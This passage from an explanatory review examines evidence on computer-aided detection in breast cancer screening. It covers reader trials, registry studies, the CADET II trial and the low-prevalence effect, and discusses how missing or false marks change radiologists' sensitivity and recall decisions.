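| Recalled a healthy woman with false marks | 18.9% | 20.0% |

In every row, the change is in the direction expected if readers were following the marks. Only the difference in the third row is statistically significant, and it reflects a benefit of unmarked mammograms that the software's designers had not planned for. Readers seem to have used the absence of marks to settle their doubts about healthy women.

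The first column also shows that the software was least helpful on the cancers where readers most needed help. Without seeing the marks, readers missed 57% of the cancers that the software failed to mark and 14% of those that it marked. If readers had recalled every correctly marked cancer and still recalled the unmarked ones they had found without the software, sensitivity would have risen by 10.5 percentage points. It rose by half a point, mainly because readers looked at correct marks and dismissed them.

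Alberdi and colleagues also watched readers at work and asked them to think aloud. One reader said of a woman with dense breasts that "without the prompt I'd probably let it go", and decided to recall her. The instructions were to use prompts only as a guide to where to look, but this reader used one as a second opinion.

### Twenty cancers that the software missed

The trial contained only about 16 cancers that the software had failed to mark, too few to show clearly how such failures affect readers. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore assembled a new set of 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer, for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004). The software had missed 20 of the 30 cancers, leaving nine mammograms blank and marking only the wrong places on the other 11. Twenty readers from the original trial judged the set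 with CAD. Nobody told them that the software would perform much worse than it had in the trial, and several of the 10 who later returned a questionnaire had not noticed.

These readers recalled only 52% of the cancers. To check whether the cases were simply very difficult, the researchers gave them to 19 other readers without CAD, who recalled 68%.

| What the software had done | Recalled with CAD | Recalled without CAD |
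|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer (10 women) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other places (11 women with cancer) | 53% | 66% |
| Left the mammogram blank (9 women with cancer) | 21% | 46% |
| Put false marks on a healthy woman (12 women) | 8% | 13% |
| Left a healthy woman's mammogram blank (18 women) | 6% | 12% |

The gap is largest for the unmarked mammograms of women with cancer, as one would expect if readers took a lack of marks as reassurance. But the readers with CAD recalled fewer women in every row, including the first, where the marks should have helped them. Although that difference was not statistically significant, it is a reason to suspect that the two groups differed from the start.

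The two groups may well have differed from the start, because the researchers did not assign readers to them at random. They planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. Twelve of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it. All the readers with CAD had used the software in the earlier trial, while eight of those without it had not taken part in that trial. If the readers with CAD were stricter to begin with, they would have recalled fewer women with or without marks. One rough correction is to treat the nine-point gap in the first row as the existing difference between the groups. The blank mammograms would then account for 16 points, not 25. This correction may be too large or too small, since nobody knows how much the correct marks helped.

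In signal detection terms, the readers with CAD had a much stricter criterion on the blank mammograms (1.18 compared with 0.64) and a lower d′ (0.75 compared with 1.07). If only the criterion had differed, they would have recalled about 26% of the cancers on these mammograms instead of 21%. The stricter criterion therefore accounts for about 20 of the 25 percentage points separating the groups, although this split is very approximate because there were only nine cancers.

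Alberdi and colleagues offer two explanations for the missed cancers. Readers may have stopped searching early because they saw no marks, or they may have noticed something doubtful and dismissed it because the software had not marked it. The recall figures fit either explanation, because a reader who stops early will find fewer cancers and also fewer harmless features to worry about. In their later paper, the researchers favour the second explanation because they had seen readers use a missing mark as a reason not to recall, but had found no evidence that readers paid less attention to mammograms without marks.

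Six experienced readers re-examined the 30 cancers, knowing where each one was, and from their comments the researchers classed six as probably invisible. Excluding those six cancers, sensitivity was 61% with CAD and 73% without it. For cancers on mammograms with no prompts, it was 33% with CAD and 54% without, the figures given earlier to illustrate omission errors.

Four of the probably invisible cancers were on blank mammograms. The two sets of percentages imply that unaided readers recalled these four women more than a third of the time, while readers with CAD hardly ever did. If the cancers really were invisible, the unaided readers must have been reacting to something else in the image, and part of their advantage came from being more willing to recall these women for the wrong reason.

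### Recalls for the wrong reason

In *CAD in mammography* (2008), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues returned to the original trial to find out what readers had seen. Readers in the trial had marked each suspicious feature on a paper diagram. The researchers copied the marks from 2,889 of these reports into a database and compared them with the cancer locations identified by an expert radiologist. They focused on the 45 cancers that at least one reader had missed.

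About 13.5% of the decisions to recall the women with cancer were based on a feature that was not the cancer. Readers made 196 such decisions with CAD and 196 without it, though often not for the same women. Such a recall may still lead doctors to the cancer, but it directs them to the wrong place first. The number of recalled cancers is therefore a poor measure of how well the software helps readers find them.

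The expert identified 82 cancerous features in the 45 mammograms. When the software marked a feature correctly, readers with CAD were 2.0 percentage points more likely to call it suspicious than readers without CAD. When it did not, they were 3.7 points less likely to do so. The software marked more features correctly than not, so the two effects almost cancelled out. Marks in the wrong place made readers 4.9 points more likely to call a harmless feature suspicious, a larger effect than the 2.8 points for a correct mark on a cancer.

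These results show that readers did not ignore the marks. The same 50 people read every case in both conditions, so differences between groups of readers cannot have inflated the effects, which are much smaller than the gaps in the 2004 study. In a typical test set, a missing mark probably causes a loss closer to four points than 25. The larger figure may reflect an unusually difficult set as well as differences between the readers. Both figures come from tests in which a third or more of the women had cancer, and neither measures the effect in routine practice.

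Alberdi and colleagues object to calling this dependence complacency. Readers saw many false marks, and a lack of marks usually meant a woman was healthy. Some reliance on the marks may be unavoidable under those conditions, and if so, telling readers to be more careful would not remove it.

### Readers who gain and readers who lose

An average effect of zero can hide opposite effects on different readers. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, looked for such effects in the trial by comparing each reader's two decisions about the same cancer. They call a decision aided if the reader recalled the woman only with CAD, and hindered if the reader recalled her only without it. The probability of a correct decision then has two parts in each condition:

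P(correct with CAD) = P(both correct) + P(aided)

P(correct without CAD) = P(both correct) + P(hindered)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the shared part:

Net effect of CAD = P(aided) − P(hindered)

The counts in Alberdi and colleagues' 2005 paper show how this works. There were 2,988 pairs of decisions about cancers.

| | Aided | Hindered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software marked the cancer | 147 | 113 | +34 |
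| Software did not mark the cancer | 73 | 89 | −16 |
| All cancers | 220 | 202 | +18 |

CAD aided 7.4% of the decisions and hindered 6.8%, a net gain of 0.6 percentage points. Many of these changes were probably not caused by the software, because readers often change their minds when they see a difficult mammogram twice. Such changes should go in both directions equally often and cancel out, so they cannot easily explain why the net effect was positive when the software was right and negative when it was wrong.

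To find out who gained and who lost, Povyakalo and colleagues needed a measure of each cancer and each reader. They defined the difficulty of a cancer as the share of the 50 readers who missed it without CAD. Eighteen of the 60 cancers had a difficulty of zero, meaning that every reader had recalled them. For a reader's ability they used

ability = sensitivity + specificity − 1

which is the same as the share of cancers recalled minus the share of healthy women recalled. A reader who recalled women at random would score 0 and a perfect reader would score 1. Someone who recalled 80% of the cancers and 20% of the healthy women would score 0.6. The real readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76 without CAD.

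The researchers then fitted curves that predicted the chance of a correct recall from the cancer's difficulty and the reader's ability, separately for decisions with and without CAD. They grouped the readers and cancers according to where CAD raised the predicted chance and where it lowered it. Among the 44 less discriminating readers, CAD raised sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). Among the six most discriminating readers, it lowered sensitivity on the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7).

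The second effect is about nine times as large in percentage points but involves far fewer decisions. The gain of 1.6 points is about 32 extra recalls among nearly 2,000 decisions, while the loss of 14.5 points is about 13 lost recalls among 89. Without CAD, the top six recalled 40% of the harder cancers and the other readers 29%, so the loss was larger than their 11-point lead.

The result for the top six readers calls for caution. The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers chose the dividing lines between groups after seeing where the effects were. This makes a difference between the groups easier to find and the confidence intervals too narrow. They also ranked readers by how well they had done without CAD. Some of the top six will have been lucky in that session, so their scores would have fallen in the other session even if CAD had no effect. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that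 this explains the loss, because ability was only weakly related to sensitivity without CAD, but six readers and 15 cancers are too few to make that very reassuring.

The 2008 analysis of individual features addressed the problem of luck by ranking readers on both sessions together. It still found that correct marks helped the less effective readers, and that the most effective 10 to 20% did somewhat worse with them on features of moderate difficulty. Both analyses use the same 50 readers, so the second is a check on the method and not a replication. It is also odd that a correct mark would make a good reader miss a cancer. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that marks may distract such readers, or that the many false marks may make them less suspicious of a doubtful feature when it has a mark. But the readers had no previous experience with CAD, so they could have learned this response only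 during the training and the trial.

A small Korean study gives no sign that computer-aided detection (CAD) held specialists back. *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system* (Jung, Kang and colleagues, 2014) compared seven breast radiologists with 13 trainees on 100 sets of images. With CAD, sensitivity rose from 81.1% to 84.3% for the specialists and from 75.4% to 78.0% for the trainees. Specificity rose slightly for the specialists and fell for the trainees. None of these changes was statistically significant, so the study is weak evidence either way. It also did not separate the cancers by difficulty, so the average could have hidden a loss on a few hard ones.

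The team that ran the British trial had found no evidence that CAD affected more and less able readers differently. Hundreds of paired decisions support the conclusion that CAD helped on some cases and hurt on others. That conclusion seems safer than the claim that CAD harms the best readers, which depends heavily on six people.

### Messages in place of marks

A mark on an image catches the eye and covers some of the tissue, which might be why people miss cancers elsewhere in the image. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, replaced the marks with a text message beside the mammogram. They ran four experiments with 152 people from a University of Warwick research panel, who took part for course credit. Each person judged 300 images, 30 of which contained a cancer that the researchers had pasted in.

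The message did not say where on the image the suspected cancer was. It warned of cancer on 20 of the 30 images with a cancer and on 90 of the 270 without one, so it was correct for two thirds of the images in each group. Participants knew that it could be wrong but not how often.

| | Message when the software suspected cancer | Message on the other images |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | "Cancer Present" | none |
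| Experiment 2 | "Cancer Likely" | none |
| Experiment 3 | "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
| Experiment 4 | "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

Across the four experiments, people missed more cancers without a warning and gave more false alarms with one, so the effect does not require an eye-catching mark. The warning had a large effect on the criterion and no significant overall effect on d′. It mostly changed how willing people were to report a cancer, much as with the 19 radiologists who saw many false marks.

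Patterson and Kunar measure over-reliance as the difference in errors between images with and without a warning. This measure is flawed because even an ideal user of the software would show such a difference. About 18% of the images with a warning contained a cancer (20 of 110), compared with 5% of the rest (10 of 190). A sensible person would therefore need less evidence to report a cancer when there was a warning, and would miss more of the cancers without one. Experiments 3 and 4 also needed a comparison with people who saw no messages, as the researchers acknowledge.

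Across experiments, people missed more cancers when every image carried a verdict than when messages appeared only as warnings. The gap in missed cancers between images with and without a warning was also larger. Yet "Cancer Absent" gave them no more information than a missing message, since both were wrong about the same share of images, so the extra misses must come from the way people respond to an explicit statement. The gap was also larger for "Cancer Present" than for "Cancer Likely", although the two messages were equally accurate. Participants had no feedback during the main task and might reasonably have taken the firmer wording to mean a more reliable system.

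However, people missed the fewest cancers overall in experiment 1, which used the firmer wording: the software said "Cancer Present" or nothing. They also gave no more false alarms than in the other three experiments.

In experiment 2, people missed more cancers when the message said "Cancer Likely" than when there was no message, which is the opposite of over-reliance. They may have taken the tentative wording as a reason for doubt, but people who saw the same words in experiment 4 did not respond that way. The images were identical across the experiments, and Patterson and Kunar have no explanation. The result could be due to chance, since there were 39 people and each saw only 10 cancers without a warning. Experiment 2 also narrows the average gap for the arrangement in which only some images have messages, so it is harder to say how much of the difference between that arrangement and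 messages on every image is due to the explicit verdict.

The participants were not radiologists. To qualify, they only had to classify at least 70% of 20 practice images correctly, whereas a British reader judges thousands of mammograms each year. They saw one image at a time, with no second view of the breast and no earlier mammograms, so they had less evidence to weigh against the message. Experienced readers might rely on the message less. Cancer was also more than 10 times as common as in real screening, and people search differently when targets are very rare. The experiments are better evidence that a message's wording and frequency matter than of how many cancers a professional would miss because of it.

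## Computer-aided detection in routine mammography

American radiologists were already using the same kind of software in routine screening while many of the reader experiments were under way. Researchers could later use cancer registries to assess how well those radiologists had performed.

### Approval, payment and adoption

The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography in 1998. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015), the early studies supporting CAD measured how many cancers the software could mark on selected mammograms. A mark helps a woman only if the radiologist acts on it, and those studies did not measure whether radiologists did.

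In 2001, radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD) on fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. Medicare, the federal insurance programme that covers most older Americans, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. In a group of community clinics, 83% of screening mammograms in 2012 were digital images read with CAD. Medicare paid about $7 an examination and many private insurers paid more than $20. Lehman and colleagues estimated that CAD cost over $400 million a year in total.

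The timing suggests that payment mattered a great deal, but it was probably not the only cause. Clinics were also replacing film with digital images in these years, which made CAD easier to use because film had to be scanned before the software could analyse it.

### American clinics before and after CAD

Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, led two large studies of CAD in ordinary practice. For the first, published in 2007, his team linked 429,345 mammograms taken from 1998 to 2002 at 43 facilities in three states to cancer registries. Seven of the facilities introduced CAD during that time. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, a later review, cites the study as evidence that CAD reduced radiologists' overall accuracy, but the figures for the seven facilities are more ambiguous.

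| | Before CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 84,900 | 31,186 |
| Cancers diagnosed within a year | 438 | 156 |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Recalls per 1,000 mammograms | 101 | 132 |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Invasive cancers detected per 1,000 | 2.98 | 2.63 |
| Ductal carcinomas in situ detected per 1,000 | 1.17 | 1.57 |

The fall in specificity and the rise in biopsies were statistically significant, but the rise in sensitivity was not. Fenton's team estimated that, if the rise in sensitivity was real, CAD led to about 157 extra recalls and 15 extra biopsies for each additional cancer found. The additional cancers may have been mostly ductal carcinomas in situ, which are confined to the milk ducts and generally less dangerous than invasive cancers. CAD software is good at marking calcifications, a common sign of this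 condition.

Treating the radiologists at the seven facilities as a single reader gives a d′ of 2.15 before CAD and 2.13 with it, and the criterion falls from 0.22 to 0.07. On these figures, the radiologists became more willing to recall women but remained about as good at distinguishing cancers from healthy tissue.

Fenton's team reached a less favourable conclusion with a statistical model of all 43 facilities. They estimated the area under the curve, which is the chance that a reader would find a mammogram with cancer more suspicious than one without. It was 0.919 without CAD and 0.871 with it. The model adjusted for the women's age and breast density and for the radiologists' experience, but the result still depends partly on comparing the seven facilities that used CAD with 36 that never did.

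The second study, published in 2011, extended the data to 2006. MDedge's *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy* reports that it covered 1.6 million film mammograms from 90 facilities in seven states, and that 25 of the facilities adopted CAD. The harm was much smaller than in the first study. At the facilities that adopted CAD, specificity fell from 91.9% to 91.4% and the recall rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, according to NEJM Clinician. Sensitivity did not measurably change. Radiologists using CAD were no more likely to find invasive cancers while they were small or early-stage, which is the main purpose of screening.

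The two studies probably share many of the same mammograms, since the second covers the years and states of the first. The second is therefore better treated as a larger, more reliable estimate than as independent confirmation. An accompanying editorial called the existing software "more harmful than beneficial", according to Health Imaging's *JNCI* report. That is a strong verdict on about five extra recalls per 1,000 women, though even a small harm is hard to justify without a measurable benefit.

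### The same radiologists with and without CAD

Lehman and colleagues studied digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, when CAD was more familiar. They compared 495,818 examinations read with CAD to 129,807 read without it. The readers were 271 radiologists at 66 facilities, of whom 82 always used CAD, 82 never did and 107 sometimes did.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all radiologists | 85.3% | 87.3% |
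| Specificity, all radiologists | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Sensitivity, the 107 who worked both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |
| Specificity, the 107 who worked both ways | 90.7% | 89.6% |

Across all the radiologists, neither difference was statistically significant. Radiologists detected 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations both with and without CAD, although slightly more of these were ductal carcinomas in situ with CAD. Excluding each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results, so inexperience with the software is unlikely to explain them.

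More worryingly, the 107 radiologists missed 16.7% of cancers with CAD and 10.4% without it. The adjusted odds of detecting a cancer were about half as high with CAD (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). They also recalled slightly fewer healthy women when they used CAD, so they may have applied a slightly stricter threshold for recall. But that change alone would have lowered sensitivity by about one percentage point instead of six.

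This comparison removes differences in skill between radiologists who use CAD and those who do not, but it leaves differences between sites, because these radiologists used CAD at some sites and not at others. One site may have had better images or women whose cancers were easier to see. Some radiologists may also have used CAD for the more difficult mammograms. The group had only 45,990 unaided examinations, which would have included roughly 225 cancers at the rate for all unaided examinations. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about the result, and the confidence interval only just excludes no effect.

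They nevertheless questioned whether insurers should keep paying for CAD. Claire Pillar of HealthManagement.org quotes Fenton as saying that insurers should stop. He also suggested that digital images might have improved radiologists' reading so much that any benefit of CAD was no longer detectable.

### Cancers that the software left unmarked

The American registries recorded whether a facility used CAD but not what the software marked on each mammogram, so researchers had to return to a test set to find out how radiologists respond to a missing mark. In Taplin's study, 19 radiologists each read 341 mammograms with and without CAD, in sessions six months apart. The mammograms came from 114 women who were diagnosed with cancer within a year, 113 who were diagnosed in the following year and 114 who stayed free of cancer for two years.

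Patient Care's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer* gives the sensitivity for cancers diagnosed within a year.

| | Without CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 63.2% | 62.0% |
| Cancers that the software marked | 82.7% | 83.1% |
| Cancers that the software did not mark | 37.4% | 30.1% |

With computer-aided detection, the radiologists found hardly any more of the marked cancers, most of which they could find without it. The share of unmarked cancers they found fell by seven percentage points, a drop of about a fifth from their unaided rate. The difference between marked and unmarked cancers was statistically significant, and the later cancers showed a similar pattern.

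The same people read the same mammograms with and without the software, so differences in skill or in the women selected can't explain the loss. It is larger than the loss of about two points in the British trial of 50 readers, and much smaller than the 25-point gap in the set of cases chosen because the software had failed on them. But two thirds of the women in Taplin's set developed cancer within two years, so a radiologist in ordinary practice might give a missing mark more or less weight.

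### One reader with CAD against two readers

The most favourable evidence comes from England. In the CADET II trial, which Fiona Gilbert of the University of Aberdeen led, researchers compared one reader using CAD with the usual two readers. They randomly assigned 31,057 women at three screening centres to one method, the other or both, in a ratio that put 28 of every 30 women in the group that received both. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports these results for that group:

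| | One reader with CAD | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected, of 227 | 198 | 199 |
| Women recalled | 3.9% | 3.4% |

The difference in recall was small but statistically significant, at about five extra recalls per 1,000 women. A screening service might accept this increase to free half of its readers' time.

Both methods found 170 of the 227 cancers. One reader with CAD found another 28 that two readers missed, and two readers found 29 that one reader with CAD missed. With 57 disagreements, chance could produce a difference of 15 in either direction, so the trial is compatible with either method finding about 6% more of the 227 cancers than the other. The reported percentages, 87.2% for one reader with CAD and 87.7% for two readers, are higher than the true sensitivities because the 227 do not include cancers that both methods missed.

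CADET II tested whether one reader with CAD could match two readers, which is a different question from that of the American studies it is often set against. No woman in the trial had her mammogram read by one person without CAD, so the trial did not directly measure what the software added. The evidence for a benefit is indirect, because it relies on the general finding that two readers detect more cancers than one. One reader with CAD matched two, but this may be because English readers are so good that a second reader adds little.

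Readers' experience may explain some of the contrast with the United States. Marco Rosselli Del Turco said in ecancer's *Study shows that computer-aided detection has a role to play* that the result applied only to radiologists who read more than 5,000 mammograms a year, and that others would probably recall more women. In Fenton's first study, radiologists who read 2,000 or fewer a year handled about half of the mammograms read with CAD. Health Imaging's *Study shows breast CAD enhances single-reader performance* reports that, among experienced readers at a North Carolina practice, CAD raised a single reader's sensitivity with only a small rise in recalls. But experience does not easily explain the British reader trial, in which the best readers seemed to lose the most from CAD.

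### Why the results were disappointing

The number of false marks is an obvious possible explanation. Lehman and colleagues describe an optimistic case in which CAD helps radiologists find one extra cancer per 1,000 women. To find it, they would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks. If they sometimes failed to dismiss one, recalls would rise, as they did in both of Fenton's studies. By the time of the digital study, recalls were no higher with CAD, so radiologists seem to have learned to dismiss nearly all the false marks.

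That habit could also lead them to dismiss correct marks. Gilbert's team looked for this in CADET II, and AuntMinnie's *Why are correct CAD marks ignored?* reports that readers using CAD ignored correct marks on 16 of 201 cancers. They ignored 5% of correctly marked masses, 10% of microcalcifications and four of the seven distortions in the surrounding tissue. They were more likely to ignore marks on subtle cancers, where a second opinion would be most useful, but the researchers found no other clear pattern. If the review included only cancers that one of the two methods had found, the true number of ignored marks would be higher.

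Ignored marks can explain why CAD brought so little benefit, but not why radiologists would do worse with it. Worse performance could result from over-reliance on CAD or from differences between the sites, the women screened or the readers. Some comparisons can rule out more of these explanations than others.

| Comparison | Same women | Same readers | Marks known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven American facilities before and after CAD | No | Perhaps mostly | No |
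| All 271 American radiologists | No | Partly | No |
| The 107 who worked both ways | No | Yes | No |
| Taplin's 19 radiologists | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CADET II, women read both ways | Yes | No | Yes |

Fenton's first study allows a partial check on differences between sites because it covers the seven facilities before and after they adopted CAD. They recalled 10.1% of women before adoption, compared with 11.2% at the 36 facilities that never adopted it, and 13.2% afterwards. Unusually low recall rates tend to rise towards the average without any intervention, but this rate rose well past it. The women and radiologists at the seven facilities had changed little, so CAD is a likely cause of the extra recalls, although another change at the same time could have contributed.

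Self-selection of readers is a weaker explanation for the digital results, since the 107 radiologists who read both with and without CAD also did no better with it. Over-reliance could explain their lower sensitivity with CAD, but so could a difference between their workplaces. Only Taplin's study separates these two explanations, because the same readers read the same women's mammograms with and without CAD, and with it they missed more of the cancers it had not marked.

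### What an average of zero can hide

In the British reader trial, gains on marked cancers and losses on unmarked ones largely cancelled out, and the same could happen in ordinary screening. Suppose the software marks 80% of cancers, and readers gain two percentage points of sensitivity on these and lose eight on the others. The overall change is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 8 = 0. A registry would show no effect, even though readers using CAD would miss some cancers they would have found without it.

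A loss of sensitivity on unmarked cancers would be hard to detect even if no gain offset it. Suppose again that 20% of cancers are unmarked, and that readers' sensitivity to them falls by 7.3 percentage points, as in Taplin's test. Overall sensitivity would fall by only about 1.5 points. In the study by Lehman and colleagues, the confidence interval for sensitivity without CAD runs from 84.5% to 89.7%, so a 1.5-point loss could easily go unnoticed even with more than 600,000 mammograms. Among the 2,520 cancers in the group read with CAD, that loss would mean about 37 additional misses.

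## Rare targets and when readers stop searching

Cancer is far more common in most reader tests than in routine screening. This matters because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. The effect occurs even without an aid or a long session, and even when an image stays on the screen until the person decides.

### Tools in cluttered pictures

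In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures that imitated the overlapping shapes in luggage X-rays. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) reports that the volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when 1% did. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, a review from Wolfe's laboratory, adds that false alarms fell when tools were rare, so the volunteers had apparently become less willing to report one.

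In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected that many such misses were slips of the finger. Someone who has answered "no" dozens of times in a row may press the same key again despite having seen the tool. The researchers ran a similar search in which 20 people each judged 1,400 pictures, averaging less than three seconds per picture. Half of them could reverse their last answer by pressing a key during the next picture. The table shows the share of tools that each group missed.

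| Share of pictures with a tool | 50% | 10% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group that could not correct answers | 10% | 19% | 31% |
| Group that could, before corrections | 8% | 19% | 27% |
| Group that could, after corrections | 4% | 10% | 10% |

Corrections removed most of the increase in misses, so slips clearly matter in a fast task, but they may not be the only cause. Misses still rose from 4% to 10% after corrections, and 10 people who each saw 20 rare tools are too few to show that this rise was chance. False alarms were below 1%, which suggests that the tools were easy to recognise, unlike many tumours.

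Kunar cites several later experiments in which people still missed more of the rare targets after the researchers had removed slips. Patterson and Kunar also tried to remove slips, by having participants confirm every answer. Mitroff himself later studied an airport security game with 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been less familiar.

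Slips probably don't explain missed cancers, because a radiologist spends much longer on each case. Fleck and Mitroff agreed, but for that reason they also doubted that rarity causes many misses in radiology.

### The same mammograms in the clinic and the laboratory

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested that doubt at a large academic hospital. Over nine months, they inserted mammograms from 50 women with cancer and 50 without into routine screening work under fictitious names. This raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. Each case went to one of 14 radiologists, who had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a planted case. Nine months later, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours.

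| | Routine work | Laboratory session |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with cancer | about 1% | 50% |
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy women recalled | 20% | 27% |
| Discriminability (d′) | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.16 | −0.28 |

The last two rows treat each set of readings as the work of a single reader. The difference in missed cancers was statistically significant, but the difference in false recalls was not. Radiologists missed 15 cancers in routine work. In the laboratory, all six readers found the same seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so the cancers were visible.

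The criterion was stricter in routine work, as expected, but that cannot explain the whole gap. If d′ had stayed at 1.79, a criterion strict enough to lower sensitivity from 88% to 70% would also have lowered false recalls to about 10%, half the rate Evans and colleagues observed. Either the radiologists were also worse at telling the cases apart in the clinic, or the false-recall rate is off by chance, which is quite possible because it represents 10 women out of 50.

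The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation would have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, so a lack of effort is unlikely to explain the extra misses. But radiologists may have missed fewer cancers in the laboratory because they recall more freely when nobody has to undergo further tests. A cleaner design would be very hard to run, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their ordinary patients had cancer, and a laboratory test with 50 cancers at 1% prevalence would need 5,000 cases.

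The review from Wolfe's laboratory suggests that rarity might account for half of the cancers missed in screening. That figure depends on attributing most of the difference between the clinic and the laboratory to rarity, so it is best treated as a high-end guess. The evidence that rarity increases misses is stronger, because the same review reports similar results from specialists reading cervical smears and newly trained airport screeners.

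Fleck and Mitroff supported their doubt by citing an earlier laboratory study in which Gur and colleagues found that prevalence did not change radiologists' area under the curve. That measure does not depend on the criterion, so it would stay the same even if the radiologists had become much stricter. Gur's team reanalysed the data in 2008 and found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had shifted with prevalence.

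### Two thresholds

A reader can miss a visible tumour by looking at it and deciding that it is harmless, or by ending the search before reaching it. The Multiple-Decision Model, which Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) set out in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, includes both. In simplified form, a search goes like this:

1. The reader picks a region that seems worth examining.
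2. The reader judges that region against a criterion and reports a target if the evidence is strong enough.
3. Otherwise the reader moves to another region, unless the search has reached the quitting threshold, the point at which the reader gives up.
4. On reaching that threshold, the reader answers that there is no target.

Low prevalence raises the criterion, so readers need stronger evidence to report a target, and lowers the quitting threshold, so they stop searching sooner. Suppose a faint tumour is in the seventh region of a mammogram that a reader would examine. When cancers are common, the reader might examine ten regions and recall the woman because of the seventh. When cancers are rare, the same reader might stop after six, or reach the seventh and dismiss it.

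Wolfe and Van Wert found that prevalence affected people's criterion and how long they took to answer "no target", but not d′ or how long they took to find targets. A criterion that governs only the final answer would not explain why people also give up sooner when targets are rare. Eye tracking supports the idea of early quitting, since *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer.

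When people search less, d′ stays about the same because detections and false alarms fall together. Someone who examines fewer regions finds fewer targets and also has fewer chances to mistake something harmless for one.

The quitting threshold also depends on how quickly people find the targets that are present. In the experiments behind *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, researchers secretly inserted a target into the display after a set delay. When targets appeared after two seconds, people gave up on target-free displays more than three seconds (25%) sooner than in an experiment without the manipulation. This suggests that prompts could shorten searches of unmarked images just by helping people find marked targets quickly, though the experiments did not involve prompts. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*,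 Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) propose that both thresholds also change with time on task.

The best summary of the laboratory work is a meta-analysis by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. It combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a condition in which 40 to 60% of images contained targets and one in which 1 to 30% did. The criterion was stricter by 1.80 standard deviations when targets were rarer (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), a very large effect. The change in d′ was 0.13 standard deviations and not statistically significant. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts in criterion, so 1.80 may be too high, but it would take many unpublished null results to bring it close to zero.

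That figure is harder to apply to screening. Most of the experiments used a prevalence of 2 to 5%, and few went below 1%. The shift was also about one standard deviation larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. Radiologists rarely get such feedback, so the experiments may overstate the effect on them. Caruso and colleagues cite an experiment on identifying abnormal blood cells in which neither novices nor experts became significantly stricter without feedback.

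Feedback does not seem to be essential, however. Fleck and Mitroff gave participants no feedback, and among those who could not correct their responses, misses still rose from 10% to 31% when the target tools were rare. They did tell participants how common the tools would be, and readers in a screening programme also know that cancer is rare.

### Prompts when targets are rare

If rarity already makes people stricter and quicker to stop searching, an aid that fails to mark a target could do more harm when targets are rare than when they are common. Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020), in *Worse in real life*, examined this with eye tracking and an artificial task modelled on screening, in which people searched for a letter T among Ls. Kunar gives the low prevalence as 10%. People missed more of the unmarked targets with ordinary CAD marks than without CAD, and the increase was larger when targets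 were rare.

Part of the reason may be arithmetical. If the absence of a mark makes a reader's criterion stricter by half a standard deviation, a reader who would have found 93% of the targets finds 84%, a loss of nine percentage points. A reader whom rarity has already made stricter, and who would have found 70%, finds 51%, a loss of 19 points. Both criteria shift by the same amount, but the stricter reader has many more targets close to the threshold.

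Drew and colleagues also tried an interactive version of CAD, in which people clicked on a location to see the software's assessment of it. This version did not increase misses on unmarked targets. But as Kunar points out, they compared each version only with searches without CAD, not with each other, so the experiment does not establish which version leads to fewer errors overall. The experiment also used letters on a screen, which are very different from breast tissue, and its 10% prevalence was more than 10 times that of screening.

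### Sorting women by risk

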